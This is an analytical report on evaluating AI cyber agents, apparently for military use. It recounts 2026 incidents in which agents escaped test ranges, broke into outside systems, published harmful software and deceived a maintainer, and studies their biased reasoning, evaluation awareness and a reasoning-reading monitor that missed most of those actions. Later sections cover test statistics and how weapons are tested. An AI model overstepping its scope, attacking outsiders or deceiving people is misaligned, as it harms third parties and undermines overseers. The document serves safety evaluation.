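*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own old test records in July 2026, after this disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed.

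Irregular, a security company that also tests models for OpenAI, built all four exercises. In each one, an agent had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. Anthropic told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that a setup mistake had left the range connected to the internet.

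The four incidents consisted of seven runs, four of them from a single exercise in which the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found the real company's website, mistook it for part of the exercise, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

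Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry. The registry removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely check new software. The agent still got into one firm's live database.

After the range automatically shut down its target, an unreleased research model went looking for the target and broke into an outsider's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine.

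In three of the four exercises, a second fault in the range helped turn an open connection into an attack. These faults were a name that matched a real company's, a target that switched itself off, and a broken stop command. On a closed range, testers might have dismissed any of them as a nuisance.

The incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought an agent could have got online, and it hasn't said how many of them actually had an open connection. OpenAI (2026) reported that in another of Irregular's exercises, an OpenAI model also attacked a real website, whose address matched a fictional target's name.

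### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI had deliberately left its range connected to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, using an existing range and a new one. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive the person who approved changes. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

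Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

These agents had clearer instructions than the ones at Anthropic. According to OpenAI, AISI's task listed the networks in scope and several systems that were off limits, though it didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the task also made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

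The 10 runs also contaminated one another, so they are not independent observations. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public view. Careful testers restore a range's machines between runs, but that can't remove material an agent has left on the internet.

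AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped it within about an hour. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything.

### Anthropic's revised judgement

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves. Anthropic said it was arguably reasonable for the agents to assume that the real systems were simulated, since their instructions said they were offline. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

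By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation to include two faults in the models, though it still blamed the setup mistake for letting the agents out. One fault was biased reasoning, in which the agents interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on the agents' own statements about what they believed.

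Anthropic found the best evidence of bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during its incident. The copies saw one output at a time and were asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs real, whereas the agent had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had asked the agent that question at the time, and its reasoning ignored the matter in 27% of cases. But in the other 72%, it described the outputs as simulated.

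The encouraging sign from July also looked weaker after Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment it had recognised the real company. Given up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. Someone who had seen only the original run would have concluded, largely because of luck, that this model stops when it meets a real target.

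Biased reasoning is a good description of what Mythos 5 did, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack.

### What changed the agents' behaviour

To find out what had influenced the agents, Anthropic took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, edited what the agent had just seen, and had the model continue from there many times. When a replay lasted several steps, another model generated the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached a real system.

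Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in 69% of replays when the record was unedited. The rate was 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firmer note in the operator's instructions cut the rate to zero.

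This is consistent with the model's answers to questions. It called the company real in 89% of its answers, so further proof of that added little. It also said it had authorisation in 75% of its answers, usually assuming that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers, which the notice contradicted. Without such a prompt, Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

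By contrast, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, extra evidence of a real target raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without that evidence. It gave up the original plan only when told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

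The timing of the reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Military agents may work for hours on orders they received at the start, so an army has good reason to test the same order early and late in a run. This experiment doesn't show how well such orders would hold, because Anthropic added the reminder to runs that had already gone wrong.

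AISI found something similar when it replayed its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of past work that a long-running agent relies on when it can't keep its whole history in view. They inserted up to 16 hints or statements that the person it was about to deceive was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 carried on in every replay they observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

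But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they gave that answer. Testers therefore can't learn what an agent will do by asking it.

Giving the agent a way to quit worked much better. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the range made the task impossible. In replays from the point where the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. If an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's has a built-in way to give up, tests should therefore check that it gives up early enough.

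### Replications in simulated exercises

The incidents were too few to compare models, so Anthropic and AISI each built simulated exercises that recreated them. In Anthropic's version, the only solution lay outside the scope that the instructions allowed. Over 150 runs, it counted how often a model did something severely harmful, which meant faking an identity, planting harmful software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and measured several stages of misbehaviour, the last of which was an attempt to deliver harmful code to an outsider. These are the results for four models that both organisations tested:

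| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver harmful code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst on both measures. For the two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, Anthropic's figure is at least 30 times AISI's. AISI's narrower measure may explain much of this gap, since an agent that fakes an identity and then stops counts only in Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also warns that its figures are probably too high, because the model running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

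The figures are also hard to interpret because in every Anthropic run with a severely harmful action, the agent had said that at least part of the setting was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The newer models did serious harm only when they said the environment was a simulation.

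Those statements were false in the incidents but true in the replications. An agent that attacks a company after correctly concluding that the company is simulated has hurt nobody, and might well have left a real company alone. So the 82% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders on the real internet.

The result still matters because Mythos 5 wrongly made the same claim about real companies, so an agent's belief that nothing is real offers little protection. The actions in the replications were also outside the stated scope, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is the right policy for a weapon, because an army that wrongly rejects an agent loses only time and money.

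### Evaluation awareness

An agent may do more harm if it takes its surroundings for a simulation, and less if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

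The same suspicion of being tested is now very common. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, says that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, the newest Claude model, Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated.

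A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, or acting on that belief. Anthropic uses a stricter measure that counts only runs where readings of the model's internal activity connect awareness of being tested to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), gives that rate as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This criticism is fair, and the direction and size of that effect matter more than the 43% to anyone approving a weapon.

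High rates also make the effect harder to measure by comparing runs in which the agent raises the question with runs in which it doesn't. At 96%, a hundred runs would leave only about four in the second group. Testers could instead vary how convincing the range is and see whether the agent's conduct changes.

### Verifying isolation

Anthropic and Irregular thought their range was closed. Anthropic says that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. On a military range, testers would have to check from every machine, including the targets, because a successful agent will reach those too. They would also have to repeat the check after every network rebuild, since any rebuild can introduce a new mistake.

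A leak from a military range could be much worse than the ones in 2026. Irregular's fictional company shared a real company's name by accident. A faithful copy of an adversary's logistics depot would contain the depot's real names and addresses, so if the range were online, an agent could find the actual depot and begin the operation before anyone had approved it. Builders could change them, but that would make the copy less faithful, and some agents do much worse when addresses change.

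Cutting the internet connection can also make a test less realistic, which is why AISI left it open. AISI now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. An army would lose very little realism by keeping the range offline if the target is itself cut off from the internet.

AISI (2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This is a sensible standard, partly because an agent's reasoning can mislead the system monitoring it. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A range should therefore have at least one alarm based only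 on the agent's actions, as AISI's traffic alert was.

### Signs that a copy may lack

The notice that restrained Opus 4.7 was a small piece of text with no effect on how the machine works, so a copy of the machine built from reconnaissance could easily lack a similar notice.

Suppose a hospital shares a network with the depot, and the hospital's server displays a warning to unauthorised users. If the copy on the range leaves out the warning, the test may exaggerate the danger to the hospital. Understating the danger is the more dangerous error. Builders might label the copied server "hospital" to keep track of it, while the real one is named only by a serial number. An agent that avoids the hospital on the range might then attack it in the operation.

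The wording of notices and the names of machines can affect the outcome when an agent is built on a language model, so a copy's fidelity depends partly on them. They make no difference to a fixed-logic tool unless a programmer wrote code to look for them. Testers can run the agent with and without this text. If the results differ a lot and nobody knows what the real machine displays, planners should rely on the worse result.

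### Orders to attack a real target

Anthropic had told the agents in these experiments that they were in a simulation. The experiments therefore didn't study an agent that is told from the start, as a military agent would be, that the target is real, that it has authority to attack the target, and that it must leave neighbouring systems alone.

Such an order might help. The agent would not have to decide whether the target was fake, and naming one server at least makes it clear that the agent needs permission for each system. But Opus 4.7 stretched its permission to cover a company with a similar name that happened to be within reach. A military agent might likewise stretch an order about the depot's server to cover everything the depot uses, including systems shared with the hospital. The Opus 4.7 result also suggests that the model was held back more by its lack of authority than by the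 target being real, and an army would deliberately remove that restraint.

The army also couldn't rely on the safeguards that AI companies put on their public models. Anthropic found that its filters against cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But they would also block an authorised attack, so a military agent would have to run without them, as the agents in these exercises did.

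Another difficulty is that this order is false on a range, where the target is a copy. If the agent notices, it may behave worse because no real system is affected, or better because it is being watched. Testers could tell the agent that the target is a copy, but they would then be testing it under different orders from those it will get in the operation.

The agent could also make the reverse mistake and take the real depot for another range. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. An agent that an army trained on copies of the depot would have even more reason to do so.

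## What a number of test runs can prove

Suppose the agent runs 300 times on the copy of the depot's network and never touches a machine outside its target. Testers can then calculate an upper limit on how often it would touch one on that copy, but they can't conclude that it never would.

### Runs without a violation

Let p be the probability that the agent commits a scope violation in one run. If p stays the same and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another, then all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper limit:

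(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the short version to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of at least one violation in 100 uses, if the rate is at the limit |
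|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes 299 clean runs, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Even a 1% rate is high for a tool that an army means to use often, since the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At the roughly $85 that AISI paid for a full-length attempt, 2,995 runs would cost about $255,000, which is not much for a weapon.

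If testers see one violation in 299 runs, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about 1.6%. They would need 473 runs in total, with no second violation, to bring it back below 1%.

### Ten or twenty runs

Small samples also give little evidence of whether the tool works. One agent succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on AISI's company range, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for its true success rate. Three successes in 10 would give an interval of 7% to 65%, so the two overlap a lot.

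A criterion such as "19 runs out of 20" has the same weakness. A tool that meets it exactly could have a true success rate as low as 75%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 95%, testers would need 59 successes in a row.

### What errors in the copy add

All these limits apply only to the range. To say anything about the real depot, testers need an assumption about how differently the agent would behave there.

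One way to express it is with a number called δ (delta), the largest difference between the range and the target in the probability of anything the agent might do. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. If δ is 0.05 and the agent searches the payroll machine in 2% of runs on the range, it would do so in at most 7% of runs on the real network. A scope violation is one of the things the agent might do, so:

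violation rate on the target ≤ violation rate on the range + δ

With 300 clean runs and a δ of 0.05, the limit is about 1% + 5% = 6%. With 3,000 clean runs it is 5.1%, and with unlimited runs it is still 5%. After the first few hundred runs, improving the copy would be a better use of money than doing more runs.

If commanders accept a violation rate of at most 4%, no number of runs can show that this agent qualifies, even if it commits no violations on the range. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *AGENT-RISK* for agents that testers restart from saved states. If the restored state can differ from the live one by enough to cover the whole safety margin, no test based on restored runs can reliably tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Their formula also suggests a remedy, because the error counts only in the share of runs it can affect. If the copy were exact except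 for one section, and the agent entered that section in a fifth of its runs, a δ of 0.05 there would add at most one percentage point to the violation rate.

This is a worst-case calculation. The agent might behave differently on the real network without committing more violations, or it might commit fewer. But testers can't assume either without evidence from that network.

Testers can't measure δ without the target either, because it compares the agent's behaviour on the copy with its behaviour on the target. Counting the copy's errors wouldn't give them δ, because many errors have no effect on the agent, while one missing hospital server could change what it does in most runs. They could compare the agent's behaviour on two copies of the depot, but both copies would lack any machine that collectors never saw. If they could run the agent on the real depot often enough to measure δ, they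 could count the violations there instead.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a test with no violations puts no limit on the violation rate in the field without some assumption linking the range to the target. All the violations might come in conditions that are rare on the range and common on the target. A δ of 0.05 in a test report is therefore someone's judgement, and the report should state whose it is and what they based it on.

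Further testing would be more worthwhile if testers knew that no condition is more than five times as common on the target as on the range, and that the agent behaves the same way in the same conditions. The violation rate on the target would then be at most five times the rate on the range, so 300 clean runs would give a limit of 5% and 3,000 would give 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind to adjust for differences between test tasks and real ones, and requires it to be known and bounded. Such a bound might be realistic for how often the depot has a night shift, but it can't hold for a machine that is on the target and missing from the range, because five times a frequency of zero is still zero.

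### The 1993 papers on software reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

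No army is likely to demand that level of reliability from a cyber tool, so the papers don't show that testing one is hopeless. Their assumptions are more relevant. Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same probability of causing a failure. They note that if this probability changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which would take even more testing.

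*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that test inputs must match the mix of conditions in use. A program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. Suppose the depot agent commits violations in 0.1% of runs on undefended networks and 5% of runs on defended ones. If nine-tenths of the test runs are on undefended networks, testers will measure a rate of about 0.6%, but the rate in use will be 5% if every real target has defenders.

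Littlewood and Strigini also give a way to forecast future performance. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, should expect it to run for a further time t without failing with this probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So it has only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again. If we count runs instead of hours, an agent with 300 clean runs has a 75% chance of completing 100 uses without a violation. The 25% chance of at least one violation is lower than the 63% in the table because the forecast averages over all the violation rates the agent might have, while the table uses nearly the highest rate consistent with the tests.

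*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding software but recognises the difficulty of demonstrating extremely low failure rates that way.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Faster computers had made very long tests on emulators feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether testers could trust the test software and the way it identified failures. On a cyber range, if the recording software misses a fifth of violations at random, the upper limit on the violation rate after 300 clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If the software can't detect one kind of violation at all, every run will appear free of that kind.

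### Runs that share a cause

Agents make it harder to say what counts as an independent trial. An agent may take 1,800 actions in one run, but each depends on the ones before, so the run is a single trial. Separate runs can also fail to be independent. If an agent misunderstands how one version of the depot's network is laid out, it will probably make the same mistake each time it runs there.

Kaur uses a standard correction for such groups. If there are m runs in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group resemble one another, the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ is roughly the equivalent number of independent runs. Suppose testers run the agent 25 times on each of 12 versions of the network, and ρ is 0.1. Their 300 runs are equivalent to about 88 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.3%. With three runs on each of 100 versions, the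 limit would be about 1.2%. The correction is approximate, but it is a good reason to build more versions and run the agent fewer times on each.

A shared cause also changes how violations are distributed in the field. At an average violation rate of 1%, 100 independent uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation. If an army instead uses 100 copies of the agent in the same operation, and all of them either misread the order or read it correctly, the chance of any violation is only 1%, but all 100 copies would commit one together. The expected number of violations is one in both cases. The second case may be worse for commanders, because they could not stop after the first mistake and fix it.

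The danger is greater when testers multiply probabilities. Suppose a violation takes two steps, and the agent completes each step in 1% of separate tests. If the steps are independent, it completes both in one operation out of 10,000. But if it completes both whenever it misreads its orders, and it misreads them in 1% of operations, it completes both in one operation out of 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that its own limits fail when attempts share a hidden cause.

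The same paper shows that what tests can prove depends heavily on how much progress an agent keeps after a failure. Suppose a harmful task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. Under the paper's assumptions, if each failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps all its progress, that holds for only 10 attempts. An agent on a real network usually keeps the passwords and maps it has collected, so the limit of 10 is probably more realistic.

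Adding a second program to monitor the agent helps less than it seems to, because the two may fail in the same runs. If the agent attempts a violation in 1% of runs and the monitor independently misses 1% of attempts, one run in 10,000 would contain an unnoticed violation. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes, the rate could be close to one in 100. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which different people separately wrote 27 versions of a program. Given a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

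### Defenders and updates

Unlike the weather that aircraft software has to cope with, a defender can study the agent and respond to it. A defender who notices the agent may plant false information or change the network so that the usual route leads somewhere else. The agent's own actions can therefore change the violation rate during the operation.

Statistical methods can handle some change. Li and colleagues can keep using old results because, in their problem, the probability of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more kinds. They note that if a probability can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials give no information about the next one. Limited staff and tools restrict how defenders can respond, and testers can include many kinds of response on the range. The results then apply to opponents who respond in one of those ways, so the bound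 depends on how well the testers guessed the opponent's behavior.

An update resets the count of test runs to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. When Zhao and colleagues reran 99 recorded runs, the number reproduced exactly fell from all 99 with the original model to none with a new one. The new model may be as safe as the original, but the old records can't be used to show that it is.

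Restarting the tests after each update isn't enough if developers keep updating the agent until a version passes. An agent with a 1% violation rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. If developers submit ten versions that all have that rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A report on the successful version should therefore include the failed ones, and ideally the final version should be tested on a fresh set of tests that nobody used to improve it.

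Repairs also bring less and less benefit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. After 40 failures, the system had been tested for 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long. Developers fix the most frequent faults early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a tool isn't necessarily safer after its latest fix.

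### Searching for failures

Testers can try to provoke violations by giving the agent misleading notices, ambiguous orders, broken connections and targets it can't reach, instead of waiting for violations to happen by chance. A violation that turns up in 1 of 10,000 ordinary runs might turn up in half the runs that combine two of these conditions. Developers can then fix the cause, and commanders can avoid operations where the violation is likely.

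A search for failures that finds none is also evidence of safety, if it would probably have found one in an unsafe system. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a search finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 runs without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

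But if the search reports failures in 85% of acceptable systems, five clean searches together provide less evidence than one clean search of the better kind. Testers therefore need to try the search on agents with known faults and on agents they have good reason to trust. They must also count each search as one trial, even if it includes a hundred linked attempts.

Knowing when to stop testing is harder. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Coding agents fail in many trivial ways, so a search limited to scope violations might finish sooner. The method lets testers check the result after every run and stop when it is good enough, whereas the simple 3/n rule requires them to fix n in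 advance.

Stress tests are less informative for software than for bridges. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic has good reason to think it will carry normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no comparable measure of stress, because failures come from particular combinations of events. An agent that behaves well on a very busy network could still misread one quiet hospital server. Stress tests are worth running because they expose faults, but passing them doesn't establish a failure rate.

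### Evidence from before the tests

Testers usually have some information before they start, which may include results from earlier versions of the agent or from other tools by the same developers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such evidence when no failure has occurred, partly because different ways of representing ignorance give different answers. After ten clean runs, for example, the expected violation rate is 8.3% under one common representation and 4.5% under another.

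Earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of new runs needed. If testers could count 1,000 clean runs of a previous version at full value, 300 more would bring the upper limit down to 0.23%. But full value is hard to justify after an update that may have changed everything the agent does. Littlewood and Strigini found that a very strong conclusion from a short test rests mostly on what the tester believed beforehand. A developer's good record also gives limited assurance. If ten earlier tools all met their requirements, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next tool an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own, assuming it is the same sort of product.

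### Formal proof of narrow properties

A mathematical proof can cover every case, which no number of test runs can do. Suppose a small filter between the agent and the network enforces a list of approved machines. Engineers may be able to prove that no input can make the filter send a command to any other machine. That result wouldn't depend on how the agent was trained, whether it thinks it is being tested, or how a defender tries to mislead it. Testers would then no longer need to estimate δ for direct contact with unlisted machines.

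Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to suit it. For an agent built on a language model, that means keeping the filter small and separate from the model. Engineers can define "send nothing to an unlisted address" precisely, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "do no unnecessary harm".

Proofs can also be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, though they thought better techniques could greatly reduce such errors. Their more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. If the agent carries the filter onto an adversary's machine, the proof holds only as long as that machine runs the filter as described.

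The approved list can be wrong too, for instance if the depot has given the logistics server's old address to another machine. And even a correct list can't prevent collateral effects, such as missed deliveries to a hospital.

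## How other weapons are tested, and how offensive cyber tools compare

A planner who wants to bomb a truck depot can look up how likely a particular bomb is to wreck it, and how far away other people would need to be to be safe. Those figures come from decades of tests. The planner has no equally reliable figures for disabling the depot's server with a cyber tool, although the US military has been working on developing them for years.

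### A guided bomb, from first tests to planning tables

The StormBreaker, also called the Small Diameter Bomb II, is a 250-pound bomb that glides to its target and can hit moving vehicles in bad weather. Like other American weapons, it first goes through developmental tests, which engineers use to check whether it meets its specifications and to fix what doesn't work. One such test in 2024 exposed a fault in its targeting software.

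In operational testing, the kind of people who will use a weapon try it under realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, explains that these tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets technical specifications. In Hwang and Bush's terms, these are validation and verification, respectively. StormBreaker's operational testers, for example, found that loading its encryption keys was cumbersome and prone to error.

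Live-fire testing measures damage. For a bomb, testers set off the real warhead against realistic targets and record what breaks.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire tests of major weapons. Congress created the post in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, so the people who build a weapon don't make the final judgment on whether it works.

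Realistic bomb tests are slow. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Navy's six planned test events for StormBreaker on F/A-18 fighters ran from December 2020 to the spring of 2025. The last two events took nine attempts, and only one of the two succeeded. Bad weather spoiled several attempts, and others failed because of a faulty bomb rack, the wrong encryption keys or incompatible radio networks. Range safety rules also stopped crews from releasing the bomb from as far away as its requirements specify.

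Test data then go to the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which the Pentagon set up in 1968. The group produces the manuals, now mostly software, that planners use to choose a weapon. These combine data on a weapon's blast, fragments and reliability with data on how easily each kind of target breaks and how close the weapon usually lands to its aimpoint. A linked program estimates collateral damage. To improve those estimates, the group has been studying how blast and debris affect nearby people and buildings by setting off munitions underground and beneath a two-storey building.

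### A hit probability

Engineers summarise a bomb's accuracy with its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which half the bombs land. If the errors follow a bell curve and are the same in every direction, a bomb lands within a distance R of the aimpoint with this probability:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose the CEP is 5 metres and the bomb has to land within 8 metres of a generator to wreck it. The chance of landing close enough is 1 − 0.5^2.56, or about 83%. Suppose also that 95% of bombs work as designed, and that one landing close enough wrecks the generator 90% of the time. One bomb then has about a 71% chance of success:

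0.83 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

Two bombs have a 92% chance (1 − 0.29²) if their failures are independent, but they may not be. If someone has recorded the generator's position wrongly, both bombs will probably miss it, just as copies of an agent can all misread the same order.

These numbers are invented, but the method is a simplified version of the real one. Each factor comes from a different kind of test, so if engineers improve the fuze, they can retest its reliability without measuring the bomb's accuracy again.

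A planner could do a similar calculation for a cyber tool by multiplying the chance that it reaches the depot's server, the chance that the server still has the flaw the tool exploits, and the chance that the tool then disables the server. Range tests give a fair estimate of the third chance. The second depends on what the depot's administrators have done since anyone last checked the server, and the first depends, for an agent, on a route that nobody has chosen yet.

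### Why the bomb's figures last

A bomb's fragments go through a brick wall in Louisiana much as they would go through a similar wall abroad, and they will do the same next year. Targets also fall into classes, so damage to one truck is good evidence about other trucks of its type. Testers can therefore pool results from different years and places, and can find out what a bomb would do to a depot's generator without building a copy of that depot.

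Planners also get feedback from real strikes. The munitions group collects mission reports, video and the planners' calculations so that analysts can check the software against what happened. The most visible campaigns of fiscal 2025 alone included about 3,600 uses of weapons.

Conventional testing is less reliable than this suggests. DOT&E reported 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025 and judged the testing adequate in 16. It could assess the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. Over the previous nine years, it found 89 out of 167 effective, or 53%. These systems include radars and software as well as weapons, but realistic testing evidently finds serious faults in about half of them, even after their makers have tested them.

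Combat use can also leave open the most important question, how much damage the weapon did. In June 2025, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest US bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. DOT&E repeats the military's account that all 14 guided accurately and functioned as intended, but that doesn't establish how much they destroyed deep underground, which is much harder to judge from video.

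An adversary can also undermine a conventional weapon's guidance. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% after six weeks, because Russia had adapted its jamming. The munitions group is now building tools to estimate how jamming affects guided weapons. Bombs and cyber tools therefore differ in degree. Jamming made the shell far less accurate, but the tables for its blast and fragments were still right, whereas a software update on the target can make everything testers know about a cyber tool irrelevant at once.

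In a 2019 interview later quoted by the defence news site C4ISRNET, Gen. Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said guided bombs stay useful for perhaps 5, 10 or 15 years, while the command's cyber tools "rarely last six months". If one tool in five lasts six months, and the same share of the remaining tools stops working each month, only about 45% would still work three months after a successful test (0.2^0.5). A table of cyber effects would therefore need a date for every figure.

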